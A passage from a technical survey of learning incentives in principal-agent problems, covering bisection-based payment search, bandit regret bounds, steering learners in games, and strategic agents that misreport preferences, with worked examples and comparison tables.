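V_h(i, j) = min over k of { p [c₁ + δ_k + V_(h−1)(i, k)] + (1 − p) [c₂ + V_(h−1)(k+1, j)] }.

Here p is the probability that the agent accepts δ_k, c₁ is the principal's loss when the agent complies, not counting the payment, and c₂ is its loss when the agent refuses. Acceptance cuts off the top of the range and refusal cuts off the bottom, so the range's two endpoints always describe what the principal knows. There are only about K² ranges to consider, whereas problems with hidden information can have infinitely many belief states.

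With N alternative actions instead of one, the number of states can grow like K^(2N). Reddi and Brunskill therefore propose a shortcut in which the principal finds the exact threshold for one action before it makes any offers for the next, starting with the action that costs it least. This needs only about N²K³ states. They prove that its expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most

Σ (δ_k − δ₁) + N(c_default − c₁),

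where c_default is the cost of the agent's usual action. The proof considers a principal that starts with the highest payment and works down. Each acceptance eliminates a payment and each refusal eliminates an action, so the search ends within K + N offers.

Their main simulation had five payments from 0.2 to 1 and three alternative actions, and the agent's usual action cost the principal 2 per round. With these values, the shortcut's total extra cost is at most 7, but the shortcut did as well as the optimal plan at every horizon they tried. A greedy principal, which minimised only the next round's expected cost, came close to the optimum over short horizons but did much worse over long ones. A principal that first found every threshold by a kind of bisection did worse over short horizons, because the interaction could end before it recovered the cost of the search.

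Reddi and Brunskill also relax the assumption that the agent's preferences never change. If the threshold for a single alternative action can shift by a fixed amount at most L times, a finite plan still exists, but the number of states grows like K^(2(L+1)). With five payments (K = 5), that is on the order of 600 states for one possible shift and 400,000 for three.

### When the principal must also learn its own benefits

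A principal may not know how much it gains from each action. An online shop, for example, can use discounts to steer customers towards a new product before it knows how profitable the product is. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, separate learning what to pay the agent from learning how much the principal gains from each action. They assume that the agent knows its own rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and always takes the action that is best for itself under the current offer.

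1. For each action, it makes about log₂ T offers by bisection, which narrows the threshold to a range of width 1/T.
2. It adds 1/T to the top of that range to avoid ties. It now overpays by at most 2/T per round, or 2 over the whole interaction.
3. It treats each action as a slot machine that pays out the benefit minus the payment, and runs any standard bandit algorithm.

The regret is at most of order √(KT log T), and grows only like log T if the best action is clearly better than the others. Learning what the agent wants adds less regret than learning the principal's own benefits. Bisection takes only about K log₂ T rounds, while even a principal that knew every threshold would incur regret of order √(KT) in the worst case as it learned its benefits.

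Scheid and colleagues tested the method on five simulated actions over 10,000 rounds.

| Action | Value to the agent | Benefit to the principal | Smallest payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Without payments, the agent would always choose the second action. The principal does best by paying for the third, which has the highest combined value to both parties. In general, the action with the highest combined value is best for the principal, because the principal has to compensate the agent for whatever it gives up. The bisection took 14 offers per action, 70 in all, and the principal's regret was almost the same as if it had known the thresholds from the start.

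Bisecting each action separately is impractical if there are thousands of actions or if the available actions keep changing. In a second version, each action has d known features, and the agent's value is a weighted sum of them with hidden weights. To compare two actions, the principal offers 3 for one and slightly more than 3 for the other. These offers are high enough that the agent will not choose any other action, so its choice between the two gives one linear inequality on the weights.

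The principal then cuts the set of possible weights near its centroid, much as in the volume-based bound on rounds for policy teaching. Scheid and colleagues limit the number of these search rounds to 192 d log(dT). With five features and 10,000 rounds in total, this limit exceeds the total, so it is informative only for longer interactions. They did not run this version, which they consider tedious to implement.

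### Random offers and safety margins

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, also assume an agent that knows its rewards, but their principal learns from random offers. After each response, it adds the constraint

s(chosen action) + payment for it ≥ s(a) + payment for a, for every action a.

These are the one-step counterpart of the IRL constraints. A linear program finds values of s that satisfy all of them. It fixes the first action's value at zero because adding the same constant to every action's value wouldn't change the agent's choices.

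In round t, the principal makes random offers for all the actions with probability m/t, where m is a constant. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest estimated net benefit and pays the estimated threshold plus a safety margin. It adds the margin because it would rather overpay than be refused, and the margin shrinks as random offers accumulate.

Dogan and colleagues prove that if an estimate of the agent's rewards is wrong by β, a random offer exposes the error with probability at least αβ². This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of actions grows, because α shrinks exponentially in their formulas. If the highest payment exceeds the agent's largest reward by a tenth of the payment range, each extra action divides the guaranteed probability by ten.

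The paper states a regret bound of order √(T log T), but this is hard to reconcile with its schedule of random offers. If m is 19, the principal makes only about 100 random offers in 2,100 rounds, and the margin roughly halves between round 19 and round 2,100. For the sum of the margins to grow like √(T log T), the margin would have to shrink more than sixfold over the same period.

Dogan and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients who take statins, which lower cholesterol. Each week for about 40 years, a healthcare provider offers payments, and the patient chooses one of four levels of adherence, from almost never taking the drug to almost always. The researchers based the provider's costs and the patients' preferences on published data.

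Starting with 19 weeks of purely random offers instead of 13 cut the provider's regret by about 71%, but 26 weeks gave no further improvement. The best target was sometimes below the highest level of adherence, because the treatment was so burdensome for some patients that the necessary payments would have exceeded the savings on later care.

### Why a learning agent is harder to pay correctly

People often have to try something before they know how much they like it, so a refusal may reflect a few bad experiences instead of a stable preference.

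Suppose an agent's favourite action is worth 0.6 on average and the target action is worth 0.5, so a payment just over 0.1 should be enough. But the agent has tried the target only once and got nothing, so it values that action at 0. It refuses an offer of 0.5, and a principal using bisection then rules out every threshold below 0.5. The principal settles on paying about 0.6, and keeps overpaying by about 0.5 per round even after the agent learns that the target is worth 0.5.

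A lucky first try causes the opposite error. If the target yields 1 the first time, the agent will choose it again without payment, and the principal will conclude that the threshold is zero. But the agent will start refusing it once its average for the target falls below 0.6. The payments also affect what the agent learns, since it gets no new information about an action it never takes.

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, handle misleading choices by letting the constraints bend. For each past round t, the principal adds an error y_t and solves

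minimise Σ y_t, subject to s(chosen action) + payment for it + y_t ≥ s(a) + payment for a, for every action a.

A choice that contradicts an estimate counts against it but doesn't rule it out. The agent can use any learning method, as long as its probability of choosing wrongly in round t is eventually at most a constant times √(log(2t)/t). The principal's estimates become reliable only once the agent mostly chooses correctly, so the principal has to keep making random offers for longer than the agent experiments.

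The resulting regret bound is close to T^(11/12), barely better than linear growth. Most of it comes from the safety margin, which shrinks only about as fast as t^(−1/12). At that rate, halving the average loss per round takes 4,096 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under a √T bound.

### Checking whether the threshold has moved

Liu and Ratliff (2024) show in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* that the principal can do much better. They also point out that the agent in *When the Agent Learns Too* only partly learns, because it chooses the truly best action whenever it isn't experimenting. Their agent instead chooses the action with the highest sum of payment and average past reward, so its mistakes can persist.

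This agent's threshold can move during the search. Each time it refuses, it takes another action and updates its average for that action. If the reward is high, the threshold rises and may leave the range that the principal is bisecting. Liu and Ratliff make three changes to deal with this:

- After each refusal, the principal immediately repeats the last payment that worked. If the agent now refuses that too, the threshold has risen above the range, and the search stops. The check at most doubles the number of offers.
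- The principal sometimes pays for actions it has already rejected. One of them may still be the agent's favourite, and if the agent has tried it only nine times, one more try could change its average by up to 0.1. After 999 tries, one more could change it by at most 0.001.
- The principal adds a margin to its final estimate to cover later changes in the agent's averages.

With these changes, regret is of order √(KT log T), the same order that Scheid and colleagues achieved for an agent that knows its rewards. If the agent also experiments at random, the principal can't tell whether a refusal was an experiment. The principal therefore repeats each search several times, tests the resulting payments from lowest to highest, and drops an action only if the agent refuses it in most of several identical tests. The regret bound rises to about T^(2/3), and Liu and Ratliff leave open whether a better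 method exists.

The last column of the table shows how large each bound is after 10,000 rounds if we keep only the power of T and ignore constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| Source | How the agent chooses | Regret grows like | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheid and colleagues | Knows its rewards | √T | 100 |
| Dogan and colleagues | Knows its rewards in effect, but sometimes experiments | T^(11/12) | 4,642 |
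| Liu and Ratliff | Same as the row above | √T | 100 |
| Liu and Ratliff | Uses its own averages | √T | 100 |
| Liu and Ratliff | Uses its own averages and sometimes experiments | T^(2/3) | 464 |

### Paying several learners at once

In a game, each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues study a principal that watches agents play the same game repeatedly and can pay each of them for its actions. The principal doesn't know the agents' utilities, and the agents may not know them either.

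They assume only that each agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average reward eventually comes close to that of the best fixed action in hindsight. This barely constrains any particular round, because an agent that has earned K more than any fixed action would have can behave arbitrarily for the next K rounds and still satisfy the definition. A single refusal may therefore reveal nothing about the agent's rewards, so bisection fails.

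Their principal instead tries to minimize the agent's total reward, using a no-regret method of its own. For a single agent, let u_a be its utility from action a and p_a the average payment for that action, each shifted to sum to zero across the actions. The real payments include a constant that keeps them from being negative and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The argument then has three steps.

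1. The agent is a no-regret learner, so its average reward is at least the largest u_a + p_a, minus a small error.
2. The principal could have held the agent's reward to zero by always paying −u_a. It is a no-regret learner too, so the agent's average reward is at most zero plus a small error.
3. No u_a + p_a can therefore be much above zero. Since they add up to zero, none can be far below it either, and p_a must be close to −u_a.

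For example, if the agent values two actions at 0.8 and 0.2, the average payment for the second will end up about 0.6 higher than for the first. The principal learns the agent's preferences by finding the payments that offset them.

With several agents, the principal also sends each one a signal before it chooses, which lets the principal study the agents separately. The principal can learn each agent's utilities up to an added amount that doesn't depend on that agent's own action. This ambiguity is as harmless as a constant shift in the reward is in policy teaching.

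The method needs far more rounds than bisection. Learning the utilities to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many rounds, whereas bisection needs only one more offer. The number of rounds also grows as a power of M, the number of possible combinations of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid growth as a power of M, though the power might be lower.

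### From learning a game to steering it

Once the principal knows the utilities, it can steer the agents towards an outcome it prefers. Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues compare the principal's results with the best correlated equilibrium with payments, a stable pattern of play in which the principal's signals coordinate the agents and its payments make following the signals worthwhile. The payments may continue forever if the principal gains more than it spends. Over T rounds, a principal that starts with no knowledge of the utilities can keep its average shortfall from this benchmark to an amount proportional to T^(−1/4), so its total regret grows like T^(3/4). Even a principal that knew the game exactly could beat the benchmark by at most an amount proportional to T^(−1/2) per round.

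*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a principal that can influence a learner only through its own moves in the game. It proves that steering is impossible in general if the principal knows only that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm. This result does not apply to the setting studied by Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues, because their principal can change the learner's rewards directly through payments.

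*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) uses advice instead of payments to influence agents. Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier methods that learn an agent's utilities by sending signals that change its beliefs, but these methods assume the agent responds myopically to each signal.

A principal may also be uncertain about how the agents learn. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) assumes that each agent's next strategy depends on its current situation, not its whole history. It proposes several algorithms for different degrees of uncertainty and evaluates them by how close the agents get to the desired behaviour and how much the steering costs. The method doesn't yet cover a principal with a fixed budget.

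### What carries over to sequential tasks

The regret bounds for bandits and repeated games don't apply directly to a task like the walk home from school, because each step of the walk determines which choices come next. In a repeated game, every round starts the same game over.

A principal could treat each complete policy as one action, but there are usually far too many policies to run a separate bisection for each. The version by Scheid and colleagues that uses features is more promising. If the principal describes each policy by its expected discounted visits to each state, as in online inverse linear optimisation, each comparison gives information about every policy.

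However, their principal pays a lump sum for one exact action. In policy teaching, a payment for reaching a state goes to every policy that visits it, so the principal often can't make one policy more attractive without also rewarding others. Finding the smallest sufficient payment therefore requires solving a linear program over all the states instead of finding a single threshold, and an error in one estimated reward can change the payments needed in other states.

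## Agents that act to influence future offers

An agent that expects the principal to keep adjusting its offers can benefit from rejecting a good one. The elicitation loop is based on the assumption that agents are myopic and never do this.

Suppose parents want their child to do a daily chore, and the child will do it for any daily payment above 2. The parents plan to offer 3, then 5, then 8, which is the most they can afford, and to give up if the child refuses all three. If the child accepts the first offer, it gains 3 − 2 = 1 a day. If it refuses twice and then accepts 8, it gains nothing for two days and 6 a day after that.

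In this section, γ is the agent's discount factor between rounds, not between steps within a round. Accepting at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) to the child, and holding out is worth 6γ²/(1 − γ), so holding out is better for any child with γ above 0.41.

The IRL constraints then record a false preference. From the two refusals, the parents infer that the child's gap is at least 5, which rules out its actual gap of 2. Checking the constraints for contradictions doesn't reveal the error, because a myopic child with a gap of 6 would have responded the same way.

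Employers have long had this problem. Zhang describes workers on performance pay who produced less so that their employer would not discover how much they could do and then raise their quotas or cut their pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It arises when the employer cannot commit not to use what it learns against the worker.

### Why a patient agent may still follow the target

Zhang and colleagues argue that strategic behaviour need not stop the principal from reaching its goal. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, they state that a sufficiently patient agent will end up making the desired decisions under these conditions:

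- The principal cares only about whether the agent follows the target policy, not about the cost of an admissible offer.
- The principal gives up if no candidate reward functions remain, and the agent then gets no more offers.
- The agent prefers every offer to no offer.

Zhang and Parkes had made a similar claim in a footnote to their workshop paper, with the added condition that some admissible offer can induce the target policy. Neither paper includes a proof, but one could go as follows.

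1. Any response other than the target policy rules out the principal's guess and a small cube of rewards around it, even if the agent is lying. The agent can therefore depart from the target only a limited number of times before the principal gives up.
2. An honest agent eventually receives an offer under which the target policy is its best choice. Payments are never negative, so the agent could have kept its old policy and been no worse off than with no offer. Since it strictly prefers the target policy, it gains something in every round from then on.
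3. An agent that makes the principal give up can profit from only a limited number of departures. If it is patient enough, a permanent gain is worth more, however small that gain is per round.
4. The agent may lie for a while, but it will stop before the principal gives up. From then on, it follows the target policy.

The proof also requires the principal to keep watching the agent and to resume the loop if the agent departs from the target policy. The published loop stops as soon as the agent follows that policy, so a strategic agent could comply once and then return to its old behaviour.

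The two-fork example shows how much room this leaves for lying. The principal's offers always total 10, so, weighting payoffs at both forks equally, the agent with gaps of 6 and 2 gains 10 − 8 = 2 by complying at both, however the principal splits the money. An honest agent gains 3 from the first offer, (5, 5), by complying only at fork B, and then 2 per round from the second offer, (7.5, 2.5).

The agent can do better by reversing its first response. If it complies at A and refuses at B, it loses 1, but the principal infers that the agent needs a larger offer at B, and offers 2.5 at A and 7.5 at B. The agent then complies only at B and gains 5.5. The principal raises its offer at A to 3.75, then 4.38 and so on, but the agent keeps refusing there and gains more than 3 each time.

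With a margin of 0.01, the principal will give up if the agent refuses at A in the ninth round. Refusing would earn the agent 3.02 once and nothing afterwards, while complying at both forks earns 2 in every round. The agent therefore complies if its γ is above 0.34. An agent with gaps of 6 and 3.9 would gain only 0.1 per round by complying, so in the same position it would comply only if its γ were above 0.91.

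The principal has now taught the target policy while believing that both gaps are about 5. Its final offer, (4.98, 5.02), wouldn't work on a myopic agent with gaps of 6 and 2. The offer works here only because the agent expects to lose the payments if it refuses at A again.

### Where the argument fails

The argument fails if the principal also wants to minimise its cost. A principal that uses bisection to find the smallest sufficient payment lowers its offer after every acceptance. An honest child with a gap of 2 would end up gaining almost nothing, so a patient child has good reason to act as if its gap were 8.

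If the agent doesn't discount the future, no learning method can solve this problem. Suppose compliance is worth 8 to the principal, and the agent's gap is either 2 or 6. If the principal knew the gap, it could keep almost 6 per round when the gap is 2 and almost 2 per round when the gap is 6.

1. Suppose the principal's regret against the agent with a gap of 6 grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. That agent must then comply in nearly every round, for an average payment of at least about 6.
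2. The agent with a gap of 2 can copy this behaviour and gain about 4 per round, so its best strategy must earn it at least that much.
3. The two parties can share at most 8 − 2 = 6 per round, which leaves the principal with about 2. Its regret against this agent is therefore about 4 per round, or 4T in total.

The principal can remove the incentive to lie by making one offer and never changing it, but then it can't learn. If the gap is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the best fixed offer is 4. Forty percent of agents accept it, and the principal keeps an average of 1.6 per round. If it knew each agent's gap, it could keep an average of 3.2.

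The argument can also fail because of the agent's preferences. A website's users can't ignore a new layout the way an agent can always ignore a payment. If they prefer the old layout to every alternative that would produce the target behaviour, they have a reason to act as if no redesign will work, so that the owner gives up and restores the old layout.

The principal's threat to give up is weaker in value-based policy teaching, because a principal that gives up still uses the best offer it has found so far. An agent that likes that offer may have no reason to reveal that a better policy is possible.

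The threat must also be credible. After a failed search, parents who suspect their child of bluffing may be tempted to start again with higher offers. If the child expects this, it has less reason to comply before the parents give up.

Zhang suggests that the principal commit to a goal in advance, try only changes that would benefit both parties, and restore the original environment if none works. He also recommends looking for designs that create value instead of taking it from the agent. The image-labelling experiments followed this advice by improving the tasks while keeping the pay per label fixed.

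### Delaying the use of information

Later researchers tried to make lying unprofitable. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal that moves first in each round and an agent that knows the principal's learning method. The agent discounts future payoffs by γ per round, perhaps because it is impatient or might not be there for the next round.

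Their main idea is to wait before using each response. If a response can't affect the principal's behaviour for D rounds, and the agent's payoff per round is between 0 and 1, then everything the agent could gain by lying is worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

The agent will never give up more than this in the present round. To keep the sacrifice below ε, it is enough to wait

D = T_γ ln(T_γ/ε) rounds, rounded up, where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ).

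T_γ is roughly how many rounds ahead the agent cares about. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the principal has to wait 70 rounds.

The agent's responses are now nearly honest, but the principal can't treat them as exact. In the chore example, if the child refuses 5, the parents should infer only that the child's gap is at least 5 − ε. That way, they learn from the refusal without ruling out the true gap.

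A principal using the elicitation loop would similarly have to loosen the IRL constraints, and loosen them more in states the agent rarely visits. If the agent gives up at most ε overall and its discounted visits to a state under the observed policy add up to f, its chosen action there can be worse than the best one by as much as ε/f.

Haghtalab and colleagues apply this approach to security games, where a defender divides its guards among n targets and an attacker chooses which one to attack. Their algorithm, Clinch, plays the centroid of the remaining defences and records which target is attacked. The best defence must protect that target at least as heavily as the centroid does, minus a small margin in case the attacker is lying. Each attack therefore either removes a constant fraction of the volume of remaining defences or lets the algorithm drop a target from the search. Against a myopic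 attacker, the number of rounds Clinch needs grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method.

The simplest way for a principal to delay its reaction to the agent's responses is to run D copies of a learning algorithm, taking turns so that each acts once every D rounds. This can multiply the regret by up to D. The principal can often do better with a method that plans a batch of varied actions in advance and looks at the responses only when the batch is over. Alternating between two copies of such a method at most doubles the regret, and the responses to one batch don't affect the principal's actions until the other copy has finished its batch.

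Batching matters most when the agent is patient. For a seller learning what price to charge a repeat buyer, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithms. With a million rounds and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,100. If the seller ran 922 copies of a method with a √T bound, the total bound would be about 30,000.

With these methods, the principal must know γ to choose the delay. For pricing and security games, Haghtalab and colleagues also give versions that don't require this. The principal runs several copies of the method with longer and longer delays and keeps only the candidates that all of them allow. These versions have a larger regret bound, in which T_γ multiplies other terms instead of being added to them.

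Delay is less practical for policy teaching, because each offer depends on the response to the last one. Suppose a website tests one offer a day on the same user, whose daily γ is 0.99. This user is fairly impatient, valuing a reward 69 days away half as much as one today, but the website would still have to wait 922 days after each offer. Ten informative offers would take about 25 years.

### Learning from reports

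*Learning to Lead* applies delay to a harder problem, in which the agent's preferences vary from round to round and the principal can't see what the agent does. The principal doesn't know the agent's rewards, its own reward function or γ. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent privately learns its type, which is drawn at random from a finite list and affects both parties' rewards.
2. The principal announces a menu that assigns a lottery over its own actions to every type the agent could report.
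3. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and the principal draws its action from the corresponding lottery.
4. The agent responds with a hidden action, and the principal observes the outcome and its own reward.

In a contract, for example, the principal's actions are payment schemes. The agent's report is effectively a choice between lotteries, so the principal can learn something about the agent's preferences from it even if the agent lies about its type.

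If the principal doesn't use a report for the next ℓ rounds, the agent will give up at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ) by misreporting, where B is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The principal can fill those rounds by repeating the same menu or using a dummy menu that doesn't depend on the report.

The principal first learns the agent's preferences with a kind of binary search. If the agent has three actions, each type's preferences correspond to a direction on a circle, ignoring scale and constant shifts. The principal offers one lottery that leans towards a chosen direction and two that lean to either side of it. If the agent ever picks the middle lottery, at least one type must lie in the sector around that direction. The principal then halves that sector and tests both halves. It repeats every test many times because a rare type may not appear at first. Ten halvings narrow a semicircle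 to less than 0.2 degrees. With more than three actions, the principal finds several angles for each type and works out which angles belong to the same type.

In the second stage, the principal learns its own rewards. It considers only menus under which every type would strictly prefer to report truthfully, for all agent preferences consistent with the first stage's results. Among these menus, it picks the one with the highest plausible reward and keeps it for a full delay period before updating.

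The expected regret is at most C√T(log T)³ once T is large enough, where C doesn't depend on T. The benchmark is the best the principal could do with a myopic agent if the principal knew all the rewards. The bound is mainly informative for very long interactions, because C grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and even with C = 1, the bound exceeds T until T reaches about 24 million rounds.

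The principal doesn't need to know γ because the delay grows like (log T)², which is eventually long enough for any γ below 1, though this can take a long time when γ is close to 1. With a delay of 100 rounds and B = 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 will give up at most 0.0005 by lying. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the limit is about 73, which is no restriction when no reward exceeds 1.

Zhu and colleagues proved in 2022 that when a principal learns contracts without reports, regret can grow almost as fast as T if the set of possible contracts is complex. The principal in *Learning to Lead* can achieve √T regret because the reports give it additional information. The exponential factor C remains, however, and *Learning to Lead* cites Zhu and colleagues' work as evidence, from a different setting, that such a factor is unavoidable.

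### How patience affects the two approaches

The more patient the agent is, the better the 2009 argument works and the worse the methods based on delay work. The middle column of the table shows how long the principal has to wait to keep the agent's sacrifice below 0.01, if the agent's payoffs are between 0 and 1. The last column shows how much the agent must gain per round from following the target policy to turn down a one-off gain of 1, if taking it would make the principal give up.

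| Agent's γ | Delay in rounds | Gain per round needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 922 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 11,513 | 0.001 |

A principal facing an impatient agent can use short delays and learn roughly what the agent wants. With a very patient agent, the principal may do better to commit to a budget and a final round, though it may then overpay and never learn the agent's true reward. The choice is hardest when the principal doesn't know how patient the agent is, because an agent that gains by lying about its reward may also gain by lying about its patience.
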